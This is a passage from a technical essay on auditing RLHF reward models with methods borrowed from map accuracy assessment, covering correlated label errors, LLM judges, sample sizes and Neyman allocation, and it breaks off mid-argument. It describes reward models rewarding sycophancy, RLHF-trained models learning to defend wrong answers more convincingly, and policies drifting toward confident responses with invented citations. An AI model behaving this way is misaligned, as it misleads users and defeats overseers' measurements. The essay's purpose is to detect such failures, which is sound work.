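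Foody simulated the same effects for maps. In one case, based on published figures for water mapping, the reference labels found 96.25 percent of the water and were almost perfect on dry land. The map's true producer's accuracy for water was 85 percent. Measured against labels with correlated errors, it was nearly 89 percent, and against labels with independent errors, it was below 85 percent. Independent errors usually make a map look worse, though in another of Foody's cases they raised the measured user's accuracy.

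Shared errors can also reverse a ranking. In *About the Pitfall of Erroneous Validation Data*, Radoux and Bogaert (2020) simulated six maps that were between 79.8 and 93.3 percent accurate. For each map, they made a reference set that repeated half of the map's errors and was otherwise correct. Each map ranked first when scored against its own reference set. Against the worst map's set, the worst map scored 89.8 percent and the best map scored 84.2 percent.

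That reference set was about 90 percent accurate, far more accurate than the map it favored. A developer choosing between two reward models therefore needs reference labels whose mistakes don't favor either model, even if the labels are more accurate than both. Label errors that are independent of both models, or that both models share in the same way, would not change the ranking.

### Raters from the pool that trained the reward model

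The cheapest labelers are often the people whose preferences trained the reward model, or others recruited and instructed in the same way, but they are also the most likely to share its mistakes. Lamparth and colleagues collect evidence that long responses are overrepresented among the preferred responses in preference data, and that human raters reward sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A reward model that learns these preferences will make errors that the same raters endorse.

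Reward models share some kinds of error with people more than others. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered responses to be longer, vaguer, more technical or more flattering, and compared the choices of reward models and people. The models disagreed most with people about vagueness and jargon, so ordinary raters should expose many of those errors. But the models favored sycophantic answers much as people did, so people would be poor judges of sycophancy.

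Adding raters from the same pool doesn't solve the problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can bias many raters in the same direction, and that quality checks based on agreement won't detect this bias. For example, if tired raters all favor the longer answer, their agreement will be high.

A ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 fits this pattern. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Expanding on Sycophancy* (2025) reports that its offline evaluations generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. The trial users came from the same population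 as those whose ratings helped train the model, so their approval was weak evidence that the training had gone well.

### Language models as judges

Many developers use a language model instead of people to judge responses. How well this works depends on the task. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* cites a study of 21 aspects of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

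Judges and reward models can also share a bias. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair used stored personal information and the other didn't. A language-model judge predicted people's clear preferences 59.6 percent of the time and existing reward models averaged 58.8 percent, close to the accuracy of always guessing the more common choice. Both chose the personalized answer much more often than the people did, so using that judge to audit those reward models would have hidden their shared error.

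Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured such overlap on a larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even after allowing for a shared provider. Using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider, and understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong.

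Newer models show the same tendency. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested one judge each from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on pairs from a reward-model benchmark. The three were 91 to 93 percent accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they shared errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Suppose a reward model and a judge are each wrong on 8 percent of pairs, with the same correlation of 0.56 between their errors. Both will be wrong on about 4.8 percent of pairs, and they will disagree on 6.5 percent. Only two-fifths of the reward model's errors will show up as disagreements, even though the disagreement rate is fairly close to the true error rate. Half of the disagreements will be the judge's mistakes, so retraining the reward model to agree with the judge would teach it some new errors.

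A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests because their errors are correlated, so the design effect for clustered steps applies here too. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from smaller open-weight models, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three stronger judges were equivalent to 1.4. Adding five small judges to six strong ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was right on 91.5 percent of pairs, compared with 93.3 percent for the three strong judges alone. Choosing a different kind of automatic judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialized decision models agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

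A developer can use human labels to correct a judge's estimate of a model's accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) do this in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, using Rogan and Gladen's formula and a set of responses labelled by both people and the judge. Their example is a judge that passes 30 percent of incorrect responses and fails 10 percent of correct ones. Without the correction, this judge overstates the model's accuracy when it is below 75 percent and understates it when it is above.

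*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that calibrating the judge once and reusing the result for every policy assumes the judge errs equally often on each one. The results of Kim and colleagues give reason to doubt this. The correction also fails for very weak judges. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge that caught about a fifth of the defects in an automated agent's conversations reported none in one batch. That result put no limit on the true defect rate, and only independent human labels could have supplied one.

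A judge's verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed if they are treated as predictions and corrected with human labels, but they can't safely replace human labels entirely. Lee and colleagues assume that human labelers agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed rule.

### When people disagree about what is good

People who compare responses often disagree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts chose the same report 71.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. They agreed more on law and science than on the arts and daily life. Raters of emotional conversations in *AttuneBench* (2026) agreed on 57.6 percent of pairs, and two of the three raters agreed with each other no more often than expected by chance.

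If every pair of research reports had a right answer and the experts erred independently, 71.4 percent agreement would mean that each expert was right about 83 percent of the time and a majority of three about 92 percent. But the same agreement could arise without any mistakes if the experts wanted different things from a report.

Asking the same people again helps to separate the explanations, because differences in values between people can't explain why a person disagrees with their own earlier choice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 of their comparisons three days later and chose the same response in 68 percent of them. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called one response much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better.

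Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some raters have no real opinion and answer because the task requires it. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. Asking raters the same question again doesn't reveal every problem, though. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will be consistent, and clearer instructions would help more than extra raters.

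People may still disagree after the developer has dealt with careless answers and unclear instructions, and this is where land and behavior differ most deeply. Once geographers agree on a legend (the list of classes and their definitions), a place either is forest or isn't, regardless of how interpreters label it. But two careful people with all the relevant information may still disagree about whether a blunt answer is better than a gentle one. If neither is mistaken, the reward model's "error rate" on such comparisons has no obvious meaning.

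Geographers choose how much tree cover counts as forest in a map's legend, since there is no natural threshold, and then measure the map's errors against that definition. A developer can similarly write a standard for good responses and define the reference label as the verdict of trained people who apply it. The reward model then has a definite error rate, but only relative to that standard. Someone who rejects the standard has no reason to accept the rate as a measure of how often the reward model is wrong.

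A developer who doesn't want to impose one standard can instead estimate how often a random member of a stated group would disagree with the reward model. Drawing both raters from that group and response pairs at random makes the estimate unbiased, without assuming that the majority is right. The estimate needs a baseline because some disagreement is unavoidable when raters differ among themselves. If people are unanimous on half of the pairs and split 60 to 40 on the others, even a reward model that always matches the majority will disagree with a random rater on 20 percent of pairs. A model that disagrees on 25 percent has only 5 points of avoidable disagreement.

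Neither solution helps when there is a right answer that the raters can't recognize. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who struggle to evaluate a response's content may default to the longer one, and that new biases may matter as AI improves and the rating task gets harder. Lamparth and colleagues cite work in which models trained on human feedback learned to defend wrong answers more convincingly. Human approval rose while correctness barely changed, so an audit by similar raters would have recorded an improvement. Correcting for labelers' mistakes doesn't help either, because measuring α and β requires a better judge than the labelers.

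The analogy with maps is closest where such a judge exists. For code, the developer can run the program on tests that the policy never had access to. This resembles visiting a mapped site, because the label comes from a different process rather than another look at the same evidence. Foody expects errors to be closer to independent in such cases. Tests miss some bugs, but a confident explanation or a longer answer can't influence them. Legal arguments and life advice have no equivalent test, so premise 4 is weaker for them.

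### Blind labels, consensus and outside auditors

Map validation has several rules for reducing labelling errors and keeping them independent. Stehman and Foody recommend hiding the map's label from the interpreters and having two or more of them separately label the same randomly chosen places to check their consistency. For a reward model, blind labelling means hiding the score, the stratum and the policy version, and presenting responses from all strata in random order. Raters who knew that a batch came from the top-scoring stratum might trust it more or search it harder for faults. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes how difficult it is to give human judges useful help when they can see the output of an AI system they know is usually right. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) hid which model wrote each answer and which dataset the question came from, and shuffled the order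 of the answers for every rater.

Collecting several labels per response can remove much of the independent error. If three labelers are each right 95 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 99.3 percent of the time. If 1 percent of responses are actually bad, the majority will label 1.7 percent as bad, compared with 5.9 percent for a single labeler. If all three labelers make the same mistake on 2 percent of responses, the measured rate will be about 3 percent, and adding labelers who make the same mistakes won't bring it much lower.

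Many map validations use consensus instead of a vote. The interpreters first work alone, then discuss the places they labeled differently until they agree. They can also record how confident they are in each label, which shows where better evidence is needed. Tyukavina and colleagues warn against excluding low-confidence places.

Preference research often excludes doubtful cases. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs where people had called one response much better. This was sensible because the slight preferences were unstable, but in an audit it would make the reward model look more accurate than it is. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models and language-model judges match human ratings less well where people disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five raters agreed on only about a quarter of the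 items, so an audit limited to unanimous cases would have left out most of the population. A rule for ties deals with some of the disagreement. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 63 percent of the disagreements were between one rater who called a tie and another who preferred one option.

A developer can also have specialists, with more time or better tools, relabel a few hundred randomly chosen responses from the sample. Radoux and Bogaert similarly use a small, nearly perfect set of labels to check whether the errors in a larger set are correlated with the map's errors. The specialists have to recheck responses where the raters and the reward model agreed as well as those where they differed, because rechecking only the disagreements would find the raters' independent mistakes but none of the mistakes they share with the model.

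The map protocol also defines three levels for how independent a validation is from the people who made the map, and these levels have close equivalents for reward models.

| Independence | Validation of a map | Equivalent for a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | The producer tests the map on training labels it set aside | The developer tests on held-out comparisons from the training raters |
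| Middle | Interpreters label a new sample without seeing the map, but work on the producer's team | Raters label a new sample from the log without seeing scores, but the developer runs the audit |
| Highest | A separate organization does the same | An outside auditor does the same |

An outside auditor has less reason than the developer to choose a lenient standard or to stop when the figures look good. But being outside the company doesn't make the auditor's labelling errors independent of the reward model's. An auditor who hires raters from the pool that trained the reward model, or uses a language model similar to the one it was built from, will repeat many of its mistakes. For code, a developer's own staff running hidden tests could produce a more independent reference than an outside firm asking people which program looks better.

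## How many labels are needed and where to spend them

Blind labelling, several raters per response and specialist rechecks make reference labels more trustworthy but also more expensive. Premise 5 is that the developer can still afford enough of them. This depends on how precise the estimate has to be and how many regions need separate estimates. Rare failures raise the cost much further.

### From a margin of error to a number of labels

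In a simple random sample of n responses, an accuracy of p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. A developer who wants this margin to be d therefore needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

labels. Tyukavina and colleagues give the same formula for maps. With an expected accuracy of 90 percent and a margin of 2 points, it gives 864. The developer has to guess p, because the sample that will estimate it doesn't exist yet. If the reward model turned out to be right on only 80 percent of responses, 864 labels would give a margin of 2.7 points. A developer with no idea of the accuracy can assume 50 percent, which gives the largest possible answer, 2,401. Halving the margin always takes four times as many labels.

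Each region that needs its own estimate needs its own labels. At 90 percent accuracy, a margin of 5 points takes about 139 labels per region, so ten regions take 1,390 and a hundred take 13,900. If the regions are strata, the same labels can also be used to estimate overall accuracy. With ten regions of equal size, the 1,390 labels would give that estimate a margin of about 1.6 points.

To convert the number of labels into hours of work, suppose two experts judge each response separately. Each expert might spend ten minutes on a short answer and an hour on a long piece of code.

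| Aim | Labelled responses | Expert hours at 10 minutes | Expert hours at 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy within 2 points | 864 | 288 | 1,728 |
| Ten regions within 5 points each | 1,390 | 463 | 2,780 |
| A hundred regions within 5 points each | 13,900 | 4,633 | 27,800 |

Labeling all hundred regions would take between two and three people a year if the responses were short, and about fifteen people if they were long, assuming each person works 1,800 hours a year. Any company that trains large models could produce an overall estimate, or estimates for a handful of regions. These figures cover one frozen policy and assume that each response is a separate item. If the experts label every step of whole trajectories, the design effect of 4.8 from the earlier example would raise the number of labels needed from 864 to about 4,150.

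Map makers treat such costs as normal. The CEOS protocol recommends reserving at least 30 percent of a mapping budget for validation, and an earlier version from 2006 suggested at least a third. The current protocol lists 75 to 150 labels per class as sufficient for estimating user's accuracy, a range that includes the 139 above. The minimum of 50 labels per class gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points for a class with 90 percent accuracy and about 7 for one with 60 percent.

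### Why the size of the log hardly matters

Labeling a fixed share of the log makes the margin of error depend on the log's size. At 1 percent, a log of 10,000 responses gets 100 labels and a margin of almost 6 points. A log of ten million gets 100,000 labels and a margin of 0.2 points, which is far more precision than most decisions need.

The margin depends on the number of labels because each label comes from a random draw. If the reward model misjudges a tenth of the log, a randomly drawn response has a 10 percent chance of being an error, whether the log holds ten thousand responses or ten million. The results of 864 draws vary by about the same amount in both cases. The size of the log, N, affects the margin only through the factor √(1 − n/N), where n is the number of labels, which accounts for never labeling the same response twice. For 864 labels, this factor reduces the margin from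 2 points to 1.9 in the smaller log and makes no visible difference in the larger one. Tyukavina and colleagues quote Lohr, who writes in a sampling textbook that asking what percentage of a population to sample is usually the wrong question.

A developer with a billion logged responses needs about as many labels to validate a reward model as a developer with a hundred thousand. The size of a region within the log also makes little difference. Answers to legal questions may make up only 1 percent of a log, but they need about as many labels as a region that makes up half of it.

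### Dividing the labels among strata

Once the developer has fixed the total number of labels, n, the next choice is how many to spend in each stratum. The variance of the overall estimate is the sum of W²S²/n_h over the strata, where W is a stratum's weight, n_h its number of labels and S the standard deviation of the errors in it, √(p_h(1 − p_h)). According to Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, one more label in a stratum lowers this sum by exactly

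$$\frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h(n_h+1)}$$

If this gain is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a label there improves the estimate. The best division is therefore the one at which the gains are equal. For samples of any size, n_h(n_h + 1) is close to n_h², so the gains are equal when W_hS_h/n_h is the same everywhere. This gives the rule named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934:

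$$n_h = n\,\frac{W_h S_h}{\sum_k W_k S_k}$$

Putting these numbers back into the variance gives (ΣW_hS_h)²/n, the smallest variance that n labels can achieve with those strata.

In the audit of 600 labels, the ordinary accepted responses (A) have a weight of 0.70 and an error rate of 5 percent, so W × S is 0.153. W × S is 0.024 for the top-scoring responses (B) and 0.075 for the rejected ones (C). The table compares the audit's equal split with three alternatives.

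| Division of 600 labels | A | B | C | Standard error, whole log | Standard error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1.22 points | 3.5 points |
| Proportional to size | 420 | 30 | 150 | 1.06 points | 8.9 points |
| Neyman | 363 | 58 | 179 | 1.03 points | 6.4 points |
| 150 for B, Neyman for the rest | 302 | 150 | 148 | 1.09 points | 4.0 points |

Neyman allocation makes the overall estimate as precise as about 840 equally divided labels would, but it leaves the developer much less certain about B, whose accuracy could be anywhere from 47 to 73 percent. The equal split is better for a developer who plans to train on the highest-scoring responses, because that developer needs to know B's accuracy more than the overall figure. The last row is a reasonable compromise because it comes close to the best overall precision and loses only half a point on B. Tyukavina and colleagues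 similarly recommend that analysts with several aims calculate the standard errors for a range of allocations and choose the most acceptable set.

Proportional allocation does almost as well overall as Neyman's rule, even though it doesn't use the error rates, because S changes slowly with the error rate. Doubling an error rate from 5 to 10 percent raises S only from 0.22 to 0.30. Neyman's rule has a large advantage only when some strata contain almost no errors and others contain many.

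The rule can also account for the price of labels. If a label costs c_h in stratum h, Morikawa and colleagues divide each stratum's share by √c_h, so responses that cost four times as much to judge get half as many labels as they otherwise would. The software library in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* sets a sampling probability for each item, based on the price of an automatic judgment, the price of an expert label and the uncertainty about that item. A developer who plans to correct the estimate with predictions should also use a different S, because Mozer and colleagues show that the labels should then go where the predictions' errors vary most.

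### Planning from a pilot: forest loss in Nepal

Choi and colleagues point out that a developer can't apply Neyman's rule directly, because S depends on labels that haven't been collected yet. The usual solution is to guess S from experience or to label a small pilot sample first. The CEOS protocol gives the example of a pilot for estimating forest loss in Nepal, in which analysts divided the country into six strata and labelled 100 random pixels in each.

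| Stratum | Share of Nepal | Pilot pixels with forest loss | Share of estimated loss | Planned labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable non-forest | 46.5% | 1 | 16% | 580 |
| Core of stable forest | 17.9% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Mapped loss | 1.6% | 85 | 48% | 74 |
| Mapped gain | 2.5% | 10 | 9% | 95 |
| One-pixel buffer around loss and gain | 6.6% | 5 | 11% | 181 |
| Outer ten pixels of stable forest | 24.9% | 2 | 17% | 437 |

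In the pilot, an estimated 2.95 percent of Nepal had lost forest, with a standard error of 0.61 percentage points, about a fifth of the estimate. The analysts wanted a standard error of a tenth of the estimate. Setting (ΣW_hS_h)²/n equal to the square of that target gives 1,366 labels, and Neyman's rule divides them among the strata as shown in the last column, apart from rounding.

The rule assigns no labels to the core of the stable forest because the pilot found no loss there. Without the pilot labels, pixels in that stratum would have no chance of selection, so the protocol replaces the observed loss rate of zero with a small assumed rate. A rate of 0.01 percent gives the stratum 22 labels, fewer than the 100 it already has from the pilot. The analysts keep the pilot labels even in strata where they exceed the plan, so the final sample has 1,479 labels, 879 of them new.

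This plan depends heavily on a single pixel. Stable non-forest is the largest stratum, so the one pixel of loss found there supplies 0.4648 × 0.01 = 0.46 percentage points of the estimated 2.95, or about 16 percent. It also accounts for more than half of the pilot's variance and is the reason 42 percent of the planned labels go to that stratum. If the true rate of loss there is 1 percent, 37 percent of pilots of this size would find none. The same calculation would then call for only about 640 labels, with none in the two largest stable strata that showed no loss, which together cover almost two-thirds of the country.

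A developer can make the same mistake with a large stratum of accepted responses. If a pilot sample of 100 happens to contain no errors, the developer would assign the remaining labels to other strata, and the final estimate would depend on the assumption that this stratum is nearly perfect. A pilot can give a rough idea of the total cost, but the developer should set a minimum number of labels for every large stratum before looking at the pilot results.

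### Tests of label-saving methods

Several research groups have tested whether more sophisticated sampling designs can reduce the number of human labels needed in AI evaluation. They usually take a fully labeled dataset, hide the labels, simulate thousands of samples, and compare the estimate from each sample with the true value. They usually report the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true value, which equals the variance when the estimator is unbiased.

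*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, from October 2026, is the most thorough comparison. It uses three datasets of human preferences, with 648, 2,870 and 2,017 comparisons, and the answers of 19 question-answering systems to the same 1,000 questions. It estimates the average human preference for a designated response, or the share of a system's answers that their cited evidence supported. In the main tests, a quarter of the items received labels. The reference method was stratified sampling from ten score bins, with labels in proportion to each bin's size.

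Without the score bins, the mean squared error was 7 to 62 percent higher on the preference data and almost three times as high for one of the question-answering systems. Adding a correction based on the scores, as in prediction-powered inference, helped much less because the bins had already used most of the information in the scores. Even the best possible linear correction, calculated from all the labels, reduced the error by only a further 1.00 to 5.27 percent. In practice the analyst has to estimate the correction from the sample, and on the preference data this made the results very slightly worse.

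Unequal allocation had larger effects in both directions. The researchers predicted each bin's variability from the judge's stated probabilities and divided the labels by Neyman's rule. This reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the change in error ranged from a 49.5 percent decrease to a 71.7 percent increase. In the best case, people either accepted all or rejected all of the answers in each of the five lowest bins, so extra labels there would not have reduced the error, and the rule moved them elsewhere. In the worst case, the automatic scores in the top bin were close to 1, which implied almost no variation. The rule therefore cut that bin from 25 labels to five, although people accepted only 77 percent of its answers. A reward model that overrates its highest-scoring responses would cause the same failure.

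The researchers also tried using a fifth of the labels for a pilot and allocating the rest based on its results. When they pooled all the labels, this pilot-based allocation did worse for all 19 systems than the allocation based on scores alone. An average of the two allocations did better than scores alone for 17 systems, but it did better in only one of eight tests on preference data. Its nominal 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value in only 88.09 to 93.54 percent of samples, depending on the system.

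Part of the problem is bias, because the pilot's results affect how many more labels a stratum receives, and therefore how much weight the pilot labels have in that stratum's average. Combining the labels in a different way removed the bias, but coverage was still only 85 to 93 percent for the fully learned allocation. This method's variance estimates were right on average because a few very large values made up for many that were too small, so the interval was too narrow in a typical sample.

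A more precise estimate for each system didn't always lead to a better choice between systems. With 250 labels per system, proportional sampling identified the best of the 19 systems in 99.07 percent of simulations, compared with 97.21 percent for the allocation based on the judge's probabilities. The study recommends that teams without relevant past labels start with proportional sampling from five to ten score bins, or fewer if the budget is small. For example, with 100 labels and 40 strata, 30 strata got only two labels each, and five bins per group worked better than ten.

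Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, report more consistent gains from unequal allocation. They estimate a language model's accuracy on questions with known answers. A smaller, cheaper model, the surrogate, first answers every question ten times. Questions on which its answers vary more go into higher strata, and those on which all ten agree form a stratum of their own. The label budget then follows an approximate Neyman rule:

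$$n_h \propto N_h\left(\sqrt{q_h(1-q_h)} + 0.75\right)$$

Here q_h is the average share of the surrogate's ten answers that match its most common one. Over 3,000 simulated samples for each setting, this reached the same precision as simple random sampling with fewer labels on all four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Labels, simple random sample | Labels, approximate Neyman | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
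| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | 3,000 | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, mainly scientific) | 12,032 | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | 4,329 | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving was 22.9 percent. In a separate test on MMLU-Redux, Liu and colleagues found that proportional sampling from the same strata had 91.4 percent of the error of a simple random sample, compared with 83.7 percent for their rule and 82.8 percent for an ideal Neyman allocation. The rule probably didn't increase the error because it adds 0.75 to a square root that can't exceed 0.5. Apart from rounding, no stratum can therefore be sampled at more than five-thirds the rate of another, even if the surrogate is badly wrong about where the difficult questions are. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) points out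 that the reported label budget leaves out the surrogate's runs. That matters little when an expert's label costs far more than ten short answers from a small model.

A third approach updates the allocation after every label. Morikawa and colleagues draw a plausible variance for each stratum at random, from a distribution that is wide when the stratum has few labels and narrows as more arrive. They then take the next label from the stratum with the largest gain under those draws. A stratum with few labels sometimes gets a high draw, so the method keeps checking it. A simpler version uses the variances estimated so far to choose the stratum with the largest gain, but this can go badly wrong after a small pilot. If the first two labels in a stratum are both correct, its estimated variance is zero, and the simpler version never samples it again.

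They tested this on an artificial population with five strata and error rates from 2 to 35 percent. The mean squared error stayed within about 15 percent of the error under an ideal Neyman allocation. Equal allocation was 36 to 49 percent worse than the ideal, and the obvious version had between 5 and 79 times the ideal error. They also tested a text classifier on a public set of online comments, sorted into five equal groups by the classifier's confidence. The classifier was wrong on 31 percent of comments in the least confident group and 2 percent in the most confident. The new method stayed within 8 percent of the ideal. Equal allocation, which was also proportional allocation because the groups were the same size, was at most 21 percent worse.

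Morikawa and colleagues prove that their estimates converge to the truth and that their allocation approaches Neyman's, but both results apply to large samples. Their method also can't choose the next item until the current one is labeled, which is awkward when dozens of experts work in parallel. They warn that a method designed to estimate one average may neglect small groups that matter for safety or fairness, and recommend a minimum number of labels for each such group.

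All these reductions in labeling depend on how well an easily obtained signal predicts the label that takes more work to collect. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* gives a formula for the case where an automatic judge rates every item and people rate a random subset. The formula uses R², the share of the variance in human ratings that the judge's ratings account for. If R² is 0.7, a study that would otherwise need 200 human ratings needs 65 when the judge rates 2,000 items. The number can't fall below 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60, however many items the judge rates. Sampling some strata at a higher rate reduces the human ratings needed by up to another 12.9 percent when R² is 0.8 in one stratum and 0.1 in another, but by barely 2 percent when the values are 0.6 and 0.3.

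Stratifying helps less when estimating a reward model's error rate than when estimating the quality of a policy's responses. In the 600-label audit, the three strata account for 66 percent of the variance in whether a response is good, because most accepted responses are good and most rejected ones are bad. They account for only 8 percent of the variance in whether the reward model is wrong, because it makes mistakes in every stratum. Proportional sampling from these strata would therefore reduce the 864 labels only to about 795. The label reductions in the October study and in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* apply to estimates of quality, so a developer who wants an error rate should plan for close to the full number of labels unless another signal predicts the reward model's mistakes much better.

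### Rare, grave failures

Some failures, such as a reward model approving code that deletes a user's files, matter even if they are very rare. A random sample will often contain none. The usual standard error is then zero and of no use, but the sample still puts a probable upper limit on their rate.

If the true rate is r, the chance of drawing n responses without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

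$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records match a description, allows a 10 percent chance instead, which lowers the bound to 2.3/n. Tyukavina and colleagues cite another method that gives similar limits. For a class with no errors in the sample, the true error rate could still be as high as 2.3 percent after 100 labels and 10.9 percent after 20.

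Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 labels with no failure among them. If two experts each spend ten minutes on every label, that is 10,000 hours of work. A reward model with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, would still have a 26 percent chance of not passing because at least one failure appeared in the sample. One failure raises the upper bound to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the developer would need about 17,000 more labels without a failure to bring it back to 1 in 10,000. The experts would also have to recheck every apparent failure, since at such low rates false alarms could easily outnumber real failures.

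Stratification can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but only with an extra assumption. Suppose that the failure can occur only when the policy runs commands that delete files, and that such responses make up 0.1 percent of the log. A rate of 1 in 10,000 over the whole log is then a rate of 1 in 10 within that stratum, and 30 labels there with no failure are enough to rule out that rate. But those labels provide no evidence about the other 99.9 percent. If the developer labeled another 970 responses from the rest of the log and found no failures, the upper bound there would be about 31 in 10,000. Showing that the rate there is below 1 in 10,000 would again take about 30,000 labels. The developer must either collect those labels or rely on an argument, perhaps from how the system works, that the failure can't happen elsewhere.

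The same problem arises when researchers measure the failures of language models directly. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a model with additional safety training that typically shows no failure in 2,000 attempts. This result gives only an upper limit on the failure rate and can't show whether the additional training reduced it. Measuring the rates before and after that training by ordinary sampling took hundreds of thousands of attempts, which was feasible because a program recognized the failures automatically.

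Measuring a rare rate precisely takes even more labels than ruling it out. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about ten million random samples. They reduce this number by learning where a model fails. They test models on school mathematics problems, using a program to vary the names and numbers and produce about 100,000 versions of each. Failures were concentrated in a few versions. In a problem about juggling balls, 82 percent of one model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

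The method starts by drawing versions at random and noting which ones the model gets wrong. It then draws more often from versions that resemble the failures, and repeats this several times. The final estimate weights each result by its original probability divided by its new one, which corrects for unequal chances of selection as the Horvitz–Thompson formula does. In the best case, the method needed 1/156 as many runs as uniform sampling to reach the same precision. It also separated models that ordinary benchmarks could hardly distinguish. On one problem, two models that were both more than 99.9 percent accurate had failure rates of 0.025 and 0.061 percent.

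A developer could use this method on a reward model when an automatic test can supply the reference label, as with some code. It would be much harder with human labels, because the method needs to find a number of failures before it can learn where they occur. Kim and colleagues excluded combinations of model and problem in which they saw too few failures.

The estimate is unbiased only if every version that can fail has some chance of selection, so the method always mixes the learned distribution with the original one. This protects against kinds of failure the method has not learned about, but it can take many draws. If a tenth of the draws came from the original distribution and the learned one missed some kind of failure entirely, ruling out that kind at a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 300,000 draws.

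## When the policy is trained against the reward model

Even an unbiased, affordable audit may describe only the policy that produced the log. Premise 6 is that this policy is the one that matters. The premise is often false, because developers usually build a reward model to train a policy against it, and training changes the policy's responses. The analogy with maps is weakest here, because training can push a policy toward the reward model's mistakes, and land cover has no similar tendency to shift toward a map's errors.

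### Two changes that look alike

In the audit of 600 labels, the reward model was right on 95 percent of accepted responses with ordinary scores (70 percent of the log), 60 percent of accepted responses with top scores (5 percent) and 90 percent of rejected responses (25 percent). Weighting each stratum by its share of the log gave an overall accuracy of 92 percent.

Suppose the developer now trains the policy against this reward model and logs another million responses. With the same score boundaries, 40 percent of them fall in A, 40 percent in B and 20 percent in C. The developer knows these shares without any labelling, because the reward model scores every response. If the reward model is still right equally often within each stratum, the old labels only need new weights:

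$$0.40 \times 95 + 0.40 \times 60 + 0.20 \times 90 = 80\%$$

The reward model has not changed, but its accuracy has fallen by 12 points because the policy now produces more of the responses that the reward model scores incorrectly.

Suppose the share of good responses inside B has also fallen, from 60 to 30 percent. The true accuracy is then 0.40 × 95 + 0.40 × 30 + 0.20 × 90 = 68 percent. The reweighted old labels still give 80 percent, with a standard error of 1.6 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 77 to 83 percent, well above the true accuracy. More labels from the old log would narrow the interval but would not correct this error.

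| | Before training | After, B still 60% good | After, B only 30% good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that the reward model accepts | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Responses that are good | 72% | 64% | 52% |
| Accepted responses that are bad | 7.3% | 22.5% | 37.5% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 92% | 80% | 68% |

A developer who watched only the acceptance rate would see an improvement in both cases. The developer could not use the new scores or the old labels to determine which of the two columns on the right applied.

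B can get worse because it contains different kinds of response. Some score highest because they are excellent, and others because they have a confident tone and an invented citation. In the last column, good responses in B have grown from 3 to 12 percent of the log, a fourfold increase, while bad ones have grown from 2 to 28 percent, a 14-fold increase.

Reweighting is correct when the error rate in every stratum h is the same under both policies:

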